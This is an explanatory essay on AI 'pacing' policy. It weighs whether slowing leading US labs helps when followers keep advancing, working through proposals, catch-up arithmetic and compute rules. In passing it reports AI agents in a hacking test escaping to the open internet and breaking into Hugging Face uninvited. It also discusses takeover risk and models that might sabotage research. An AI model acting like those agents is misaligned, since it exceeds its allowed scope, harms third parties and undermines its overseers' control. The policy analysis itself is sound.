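# Does slowing the leading AI developers work if the developers behind them keep advancing?

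## What pacing means and which developers it would slow

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately keeping the growth of frontier AI capabilities below its maximum speed, without necessarily stopping it. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are at or close to it, and since July 2026 many of their employees and several of their chief executives have argued for pacing so that safety work can keep up. Other developers, in the United States, China and elsewhere, trail the frontier by some months. The main objection to pacing is that they may catch up if they continue at full speed while the leaders slow down. The slowdown would then change who builds the most capable systems but not delay those systems much.

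### Pacing, pauses, release delays and adoption

Supporters of pacing define it differently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (train them to reliably do what their developers intend), and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a chosen level of capability. The policy analyst Anton Leicht defines it most broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), as choosing the speed of development, faster when institutions can cope and slower when they cannot.

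Leicht also warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. Someone may want every model to pass safety tests without having an opinion about the overall speed of progress, or may dislike most safety rules but want slower progress at the frontier so that cyber defenders and legislators have time to react. Amodei's wording is closer to a safety requirement that slows progress as a result, though Leicht counts such requirements as one type of pacing, along with limits on resources and limits on speed itself.

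A pause is a complete but temporary stop, and it matters whether a company pauses the training of new models, their release, or both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also saw little value in the pause proposals of 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so in his view researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. In practice, pacing and pausing differ in degree, since a strict enough limit on speed amounts to a pause.

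Delaying a release is different from slowing development, because the developer has already built the model and is only keeping it from the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* excludes such delays from pacing on the grounds that they do not slow the growth of capabilities. A company can still use a withheld model internally, including to build the next one. The US government had imposed similar restrictions before pacing became a slogan. Export controls put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full rollout and split it into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026). Such measures do not in themselves restrict what a company trains next.

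Pacing also doesn't have to slow adoption, the rate at which businesses and the public take up AI, and could even speed it up. A frontier company divides its compute (the computing power it uses to train, run and experiment with models) between research on new capabilities and service to existing customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The next model would come later, but customers would have far more capacity on the current one.

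### How pacing became a live proposal

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. This process, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The signatories added that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

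The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed this distinction. He thinks it let people sign who thought it too early to act or who held no particular view of the risks. The signatories' own comments support him. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather the companies designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but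 much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

Support was also uneven. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These percentages are approximate because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Senior people were over-represented. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, as did Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, while Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

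The context was a security breach that same month. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and went further than the letter, since he argued that companies must slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing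 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
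- Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps constrain different sets of developers. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic constrain Anthropic, industry coordination constrains its American and allied rivals, and only the global step constrains developers in China. In the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted no slowdown that would let China overtake. He also backed export controls (government limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries) and stronger protection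 against the theft and copying of American models.

Several competitors said they agreed with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone nearly as far a week earlier. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). President Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according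 to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

In November, Amodei restated the plan as an outline for US legislation. Its principles included a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

### Leaders and followers

A leader is a developer at the frontier, which makes it the first target of any pacing policy. A follower is a developer whose best model trails the frontier. The follower's lag, which is also the leader's lead, is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Followers differ in how far behind they are and in what could slow them, and arguments about pacing often go wrong because one person is thinking of Google and another of a laboratory in Hangzhou.

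Some followers are nearly level with the leader. If Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could take the lead almost at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody held back. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, rejected this reasoning. In a post that The Straits Times quotes, he wrote that a company that finds its own unreleased models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks has a point that a company can reduce the dangers from its own models by itself, but it cannot reduce the danger from a competitor's models in the same way. Amodei's second step is meant for that case.

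A law that slows the leading AI developers could leave out smaller American ones. It has to state whom it covers, and legislators would probably use a measurable threshold based on training compute, annual revenue or a model's score on capability tests. Companies below the threshold could continue at full speed in the United States, with access to American chips. Lowering the threshold to include them would be politically harder. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies by hindering newer ones, and that accusation becomes harder to answer as the rules cover smaller companies. This is still the easiest of the three problems to solve, since the legislature that exempts a small company can later include it.

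No American legislature can do that to a foreign developer. Chinese companies matter most here because, by Amodei's account, China has by far the most advanced AI of any autocratic country. In practice, developers of open-weight models belong in the same group, whatever their nationality, because once they publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download, run and modify the model. A government can forbid a company within its territory to publish the next set of weights, but it cannot recall copies already abroad. Leicht writes that defenders could still be recovering from Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, when an open equivalent arrives. The remaining options against developers outside the law's reach are diplomacy, export controls and measures to make the leaders harder to copy.

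That last possibility exists because followers advance partly by using leaders' work. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, a term from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. The term covers every way a developer can gain from a leader's work, including distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), using published or leaked methods, buying specialised training data for much less a few months after the leaders first bought it, and theft. A follower that drafts heavily may slow down when the leader does, even though no rule applies to it.

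### Measuring the distance

Measuring a lag in months requires a common scale of capability, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. The ECI combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for general capability. The lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a given score and a follower's model matching it. Chinese developers lag by about seven months on average.

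Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the real American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A single score can also hide a narrower gap in one skill. ChinaTalk finds Chinese models closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself. That skill is directly relevant to hacking and to automating AI research.

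The lag matters so much to the objection because it helps determine how long a follower would take to catch a leader that slows down. Suppose that a follower is seven months behind, that both developers gain ECI points at the same steady rate, and that the leader alone then slows down. The follower draws level after seven months if the leader stops completely, fourteen if the leader continues at half speed, and twenty-eight if it continues at three-quarters speed. The time to draw level is the lag divided by the fraction of its speed that the leader gives up. This calculation assumes that the follower keeps its own pace when the leader slows, and drafting is a reason to doubt that.

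### What "effective" could mean

Whether pacing works depends on what it is supposed to achieve, and the people in this debate have at least three different aims.

One aim of pacing is to delay the first dangerous system anywhere. Lifland and colleagues are mainly concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster of similar permanence. If a single system could cause such a disaster, it makes no difference who builds it, so what matters is how soon any developer does. If a follower would have built such a system seven months after the leaders and nothing slows it, holding the leaders back for two years delays the first one by only seven months. The delay is longer if the follower slows too, which Lifland and colleagues expect because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

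Another aim of pacing is to gain time for safety work. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided researchers spent it on alignment. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposal would postpone runaway AI progress by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable system of control in place. If the aim is time for safety work, a slowdown can be worthwhile even when a follower reaches critical capabilities on schedule, as long as the follower then adopts what the leaders have learned or the leaders' safer systems can defend against it.

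The third aim is to keep a careful developer in front. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that a leading company can raise its competitors' safety standards more than one further back can. Trump's remark about winning expresses a version of this aim focused on the winner's nationality, with little concern for its caution. The aim's value depends on whether the leading developer is careful enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

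A single policy can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. ChinaTalk concludes that longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But the American companies would keep building at full speed internally, so the first dangerous system could appear inside one of them as early as it would have without the delay. A leader that stopped training for a year and spent the year on alignment research would gain time for safety work but quite possibly lose its lead.

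## The view that slowing the leaders hands the frontier to their followers

Put as strongly as possible, the main objection to pacing has four premises:

1. A slowdown would bind only the leaders. A law covers developers in one country, and a voluntary agreement covers only the companies that join it.
2. The followers would keep their speed. They would have no obligation to slow down, and the prospect of first place would give them an extra reason not to.
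3. The followers would therefore draw level, and the more the leaders slowed down, the sooner this would happen.
4. The followers would then be the frontier. The rule would still not apply to them, and they might be less careful than the companies they had overtaken.

If all of this is right, the slowdown postpones the first dangerous system by no more than the followers' lag behind the leaders, and an unregulated developer builds it. The followers can bring this about without being brilliant or malicious, just by carrying on as they are. The argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, so someone as worried as Amodei could accept every step and conclude that the most careful companies should keep going at full speed.

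### Who holds this view

President Trump made the political version of this argument when he rejected Amodei's proposal in September 2026. According to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, he said that the United States was leading China in AI and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way". He also said "we can put guardrails", so he was objecting then to a loss of speed more than to safety measures. But according to The Straits Times, he called the alarm "a hoax" in a live phone call a day later with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.

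Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes David Sacks as saying in June 2026, several weeks before the employees' letter on pacing, that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would control AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration controls medicines. In September he advised worried companies to slow down by themselves. That advice is compatible with his warning if one company slows down while its American competitors keep the country ahead. The two are harder to reconcile if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all choose to slow down, because the United States would then lose as many months as it would if a law slowed them.

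US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites that remark from Reuters and also reports the opinion of Chinese experts that both American camps want to contain China. The commentator Elliot Leavy agreed with Trump in an article whose title sums up the view, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

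Amodei accepts much of this reasoning, despite his quarrel with Trump. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party that don't slow down "will pull ahead". He and Trump therefore agree that an unrestrained follower would eventually overtake the leaders, but they disagree about how much the leaders can slow down before that happens.

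Senior Chinese figures in AI have rejected the calls to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and market forces. Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and the panellists saw room for cooperation with Washington on safety. These remarks are good evidence of what the followers intend, but they don't show whether the followers could keep their speed without a steady supply of new American models to learn from.

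### An early statement of the argument

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) presented much of this argument three years before the pacing debate. In it, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a full pause that would have confined researchers to models no stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. She first argued that no realistic pause would be international, because each country could expect enormous economic and military benefits from refusing to sign, or from signing and continuing in secret, and few governments would accept the most pessimistic view of how hard alignment is. She argued that a pause by the United States and its allies would therefore push research underground and "to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements".

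Belrose described several ways this could happen. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would use training hardware abroad to avoid detection. The least safety-conscious researchers would join companies based elsewhere, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in the hope of leaping ahead. Legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.

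Most of these routes select for carelessness, because the people and companies who carry on are those least troubled by the reasons for stopping. This is the best reason to expect developers at the new frontier to be less careful than those at the old one. It is still a prediction, and Belrose herself thought some of the details were likely to be wrong.

She also expected a pause to end badly. Other countries' progress would set a deadline for ending it, and political pressure would make a gradual exit unlikely. Capabilities could then jump as developers suddenly gained the use of several years of hardware improvements, an accumulated potential usually called hardware overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing performance available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, which gives a sixteenfold improvement over a decade but only about 15% over six months. The overhang is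 therefore a much stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to one that a rival's progress ends after a few months, although companies would keep buying chips even during a short pause.

Some of the essay's argument does not apply to pacing. Belrose feared that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only old models to test their ideas on, but under Amodei's plan new models would still arrive, only later. She also expected AI outside the pause to improve at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace", not at full speed. Extending the pause to everyone would not satisfy her, because she thinks the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

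### When one company slows alone

The same argument applies between American companies, but their leads over one another are much smaller, and a company that slows down would lose business as well as its technical lead. Rodriguez (2026) explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. These losses would reinforce one another because customers and investors pay for the compute and salaries that produce the next model, so a company that gave up a few months might struggle to regain its former speed. Investors have a great deal at stake, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

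A company can also lower its standards before anyone overtakes it. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. One careless company could therefore lead more careful ones to loosen their rules.

In September 2026 OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, says the halt came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not quantify the disadvantage, and it had a reason to stress the sacrifice because it was arguing for shared safety standards. It also complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, a claim that is easier to accept at face value.

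It is less clear how quickly customers would leave. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Minyang Jiang of the finance company Credibly says that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever kept advancing. But Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the software company Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". Those customers would have little reason to switch because the next model was late. Revenue could still fall more than customer numbers, because PYMNTS also reports that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of what AI companies earn from business customers. If those businesses are the ones that want the newest models, losing a few of them would do real damage to revenue. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would collect the revenue American ones lost, so the risk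 of losing customers is mainly a reason to fear other American companies.

A developer that slowed alone would fall further behind if AI research were automated. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, Rodriguez reasons, its competitors gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, including choosing what to try next, and thousands of copies ran day and night, that competitor might make several months' progress during the pause, and the gap would keep growing. OpenAI says its AI agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Progress need not rise in proportion to effort, since the extra work may be less useful or may have to wait for compute. Rodriguez acknowledges that nobody knows what will happen if AI takes over the whole process. Even so, a company that expects AI to take over soon has a much stronger reason not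 to fall behind just beforehand.

### A simple model of catching up

An arithmetic model shows how much of the argument depends on the followers keeping their speed. None of the people named above proposed this model, and its round numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

Capability is measured in months of progress at the old pace, meaning the pace that both developers kept before the slowdown. The leader starts L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its old speed, so s = 0.5 is half speed and s = 0 is a complete stop. The follower's progress has two parts. A share a does not depend on the leader and continues as before. The remaining share, 1 − a, comes from drafting and slows in proportion to the leader. This gives

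follower's speed = a + (1 − a)s

The leader's speed is s. Subtracting it from the follower's speed leaves a(1 − s), which is the number of months of lead that disappear each month. The follower therefore draws level after

L / (a(1 − s)) months

The replacement argument depends on the assumption that a = 1, meaning that the follower loses nothing when the leader slows down. Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead and would reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12 at its current pace. If it slows to half speed, it makes only 6 months of progress by month 12, while the follower makes 12 and draws level. The follower then reaches the dangerous level in month 18, and the leader in month 24. The slowdown delays the leader's dangerous system by 12 months, but it delays the first such system from either developer by only 6 months, the length of the leader's original lead.

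Other speeds give the following results, still with a = 1:

| Leader's speed | Follower draws level | Leader reaches dangerous level | Follower reaches dangerous level | Delay to the first dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | never | month 12 | month 18 | none |
| Three-quarters | month 24 | month 16 | month 18 | 4 months |
| Two-thirds | month 18 | month 18 | month 18 | 6 months |
| Half | month 12 | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months |
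| Stopped | month 6 | not while stopped | month 18 | 6 months |

The delay never exceeds six months, however much the leader slows. If the leader slows to two-thirds speed, the two developers arrive together. Slowing further lets the follower arrive first and gains no more time. The blogger Scott Alexander used the same limit in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, where a rival two years behind allows a pause of just under two years.

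The gain can exceed this limit if the follower's progress depends partly on the leader's. Suppose the leader is still held to half speed, and a, the share of the follower's speed that doesn't depend on the leader, is 0.8. The follower then moves at 90% of its old speed and reaches the dangerous level in month 20, so the world gains eight months. If a is 0.5, the follower moves at 75% of its old speed and arrives with the leader in month 24, a gain of twelve months. If a is below 0.5, the leader arrives first.

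So the claim that the world gains only the lag requires a to be very close to 1. The claim that a follower would arrive first holds for a wider range of values. In this example, a only has to be above 0.5, and if the dangerous level were further away, lower values would be enough because the follower would have longer to close the gap. Evidence that Chinese developers depend heavily on the leaders' progress would therefore weaken the argument but might not defeat it. The extent of that dependence is disputed, and ChinaTalk rejects what it calls the "common intuition" that China would continue at more or less the same rate.

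The model may also overstate the benefit of pacing. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to increase their efforts, which could make a follower faster than before. With a = 1 and a follower that speeds up by 10%, the dangerous level arrives a little after month 16, and the world gains just over four months. The assumption of constant speeds is also doubtful if AI takes over AI research, because the first developer to automate its research would then accelerate.

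Governments can also affect a follower's speed, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips. In another episode, Rodriguez points out that Sacks, who believes every month counts, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was White House AI adviser. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time, though Sacks says ethics officials approved. His interests don't make the argument wrong, but anyone who believes it has good reason to oppose such sales, because they help followers maintain their speed.

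### After a follower takes the lead

Under this view, a follower ends up at the frontier. What happens next depends partly on how the rule is worded. A law with a capability threshold would cover an American follower as soon as its models reached that threshold.

Suppose, in the half-speed example, that the rule starts to apply to the follower when it catches up with the leader in month 12. Both companies then have 6 months of progress left at half speed, which takes them until month 24. The world gains 12 months instead of 6. For smaller American companies, the replacement argument is therefore mainly a reason to draft the law well. The argument still applies fully to developers the law can't reach and to voluntary agreements that a new leader declines to join.

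It also matters whether the new leader would be worse than the old one. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), the demand that careful companies and countries stop even if everyone else continues. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the argument is that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives don't include one. In those futures, it helps to have companies at the frontier that take alignment seriously, and companies that have stopped can't be there. Mowshowitz disagrees because he thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

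Much of their disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is. If a careful company has a fair chance of aligning a very powerful system during a race, and a careless one has almost none, it would be a disaster for the careful company to lose its lead. If neither has much chance, it matters little which one leads, and even a six-month delay is worthwhile.

Finally, people who object to any slowdown rarely say how long a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Sacks's remark that every month counts could be used to oppose a slowdown whether the lead was six months or two years. But even with a = 1, a leader six months ahead could run at two-thirds of its old speed for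 eighteen months before the follower drew level.

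## The view that leaders can slow down within their lead

Amodei answers the replacement argument by proposing that leaders stop slowing down before a follower can overtake them. Qian quotes a passage from Amodei's September essay in which he treats the American lead over authoritarian states as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. On this view, a company six months ahead gains little by finishing six months early if it cannot control the system it builds. It would do better to spend five of those months on safety and finish one month early.

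A larger lead lets the leaders slow down more, which is why Amodei wants to keep it "as large as possible". The leaders also have to watch how much of it remains. Lifland and colleagues write that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

### How much time a lead buys

Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026, they estimated that China's AI capabilities were about four to eight months behind those of the United States. But they expected China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

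In the catch-up model, those two figures determine a, the share of the follower's speed that does not depend on the leader. If the leader halts with a lead of L months, the follower catches up in L/a months. If catching up takes 12 months, a is one-third for a four-month lead, one-half for six months and two-thirds for eight.

In the middle case, the dangerous level of capability is 12 months away at the leader's old speed. If the leader slows to half speed, both developers reach that level in month 24, as in the earlier example. The first dangerous system then arrives 12 months late, twice the longest delay possible under the replacement argument.

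The leader could instead halt completely. The follower would then catch up in month 12, in line with the AI Futures estimate. If the leader then returned to full speed, the follower would too, and both would reach the dangerous level in month 24, again a delay of 12 months. In this model, the longest delay a leader can create without losing first place is L/a, however it spreads the slowdown over time. A longer halt would delay the dangerous system further, but the follower would build it first.

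The table gives this maximum delay for several leads and values of a.

| Leader's lead | a = 1 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.3 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 16 months |

The budget therefore depends as much on how much the follower relies on the leader as on the size of the lead. This is one reason for some caution about the estimate of a year. Lifland and colleagues also showed no calculation for it, and they drew up their proposals in about a week and called them unpolished.

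Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a one-year slowdown would just reach the lower end of that range. How much a year would achieve is a separate question. To illustrate their proposals, Lifland and colleagues suppose that a full-speed race to systems better than top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. They say they are highly uncertain, and the figures are only examples, but even a 40% chance of takeover would be terrible.

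Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticises Amodei for implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China, and would rely on the lead alone only if the talks failed. He and Amodei disagree less about how much time the lead provides than about how much safer AI can be made in that time.

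### When to spend it

The model treats every month of delay as equally useful, but safety researchers probably wouldn't. Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, when AI systems are taking over AI research, because going too fast is most dangerous then and the systems are capable enough to help with safety work. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

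They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference. Waiting is risky because the government might change its mind, or more dangerous milestones might pass before everyone agreed that Automated Coder had arrived. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give officials practice. They all favour trying a moderate slowdown immediately.

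A slowdown late in the process might still leave AI advancing faster than it does today. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who signed the employees' letter, saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". If AI came to do most AI research, full speed could be several times today's speed, which would leave a company room to slow down a great deal.

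### Rules on computing power

A company trains models, runs experiments and serves customers with the same limited compute, so a legal minimum for one use limits how much is left for the others. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in. Another 25% would go to safety research that they publish or be donated to safety organisations.

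That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The authors assume that the safety research would also produce some capability gains, worth about another 5%. The total is 10%, compared with 64% in Larsen and Dean's example of a company before any slowdown. Progress would probably fall by less than compute, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

Companies could try to cheat by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data and counting that work as service to a customer. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with nearly the same access as employees would check how the companies used their compute. Their plan would also protect whistleblowers and, if the government were willing, impose harsh penalties.

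Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company would struggle to separate them. The publication requirement addresses this problem. If a company has to publish whatever it does with its safety compute, it has little reason to use that compute for capabilities, because it would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. However, a company might keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The proposal is to start with a minimum share of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement works.

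Those competitors include the followers. Under the proposal, auditors would make sure that companies published any capability advances from their safety compute, and a laboratory in Hangzhou could read them as easily as one in San Francisco. The paper recognises this danger in a more extreme policy, publishing all AI research, which it favours under an international agreement but considers less desirable for the United States to do alone. Publishing only the advances from safety compute would still help the followers somewhat while the leaders were trying to conserve their lead.

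Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause on frontier training. Lifland and colleagues suggest this as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation. Companies could still find ways to run their existing models more efficiently and stockpile training data to use after the pause.

### Rules on which AI may do AI research

Another proposal from Lifland and colleagues would restrict which models companies can use for AI research and development, rather than restricting compute. Companies could use a model for this work only once a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. The rule would lengthen each cycle of recursive self-improvement, because companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

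The rule slows progress more when AI contributes more to research. Its effect is therefore greatest if recursive self-improvement turns out to be strong, when progress would otherwise be fastest. If self-improvement turns out to be weak, using older models slows developers only a little, so sceptics have less reason to object. The rule also delays the development of models capable enough to sabotage research or make their successors loyal to them.

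Amodei proposed a shorter wait in his second essay, published on 30 November 2026. Under his proposal, American law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and companies could still use the new model for safety work in the meantime. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

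In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best existing AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

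The 126-day delay is a little over four months, about the bottom of the AI Futures range for the raw American lead. On these figures, the United States could adopt the 60-day rule and stay roughly level with Chinese developers or ahead of them, even if they did not slow down at all. Amodei is therefore asking for much less than his own limit would permit.

Critics who want a stop find this exasperating. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to a plan for driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After the 14-day announcement, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

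An American company limited to models at least nine months old could have slightly worse AI assistance than a Chinese company that is about seven months behind but uses its own newest model. If the American company had to wait only 60 to 90 days before using a new model, it would stay ahead in this respect.

The nine-month rule would also encourage companies to release a model to the public before they could use it for their own research. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage, because society would see the model before it began to speed up AI development. But a follower could distil the model or use it for AI research while its maker still could not use it for research. Limits on who may use new models would reduce this benefit to followers, but would also reduce the public visibility that Lifland and colleagues want.

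### Ceilings on capability and risk

The waiting period is one of five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation, which would cover only frontier companies. Three of the others would not directly set a speed:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
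- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

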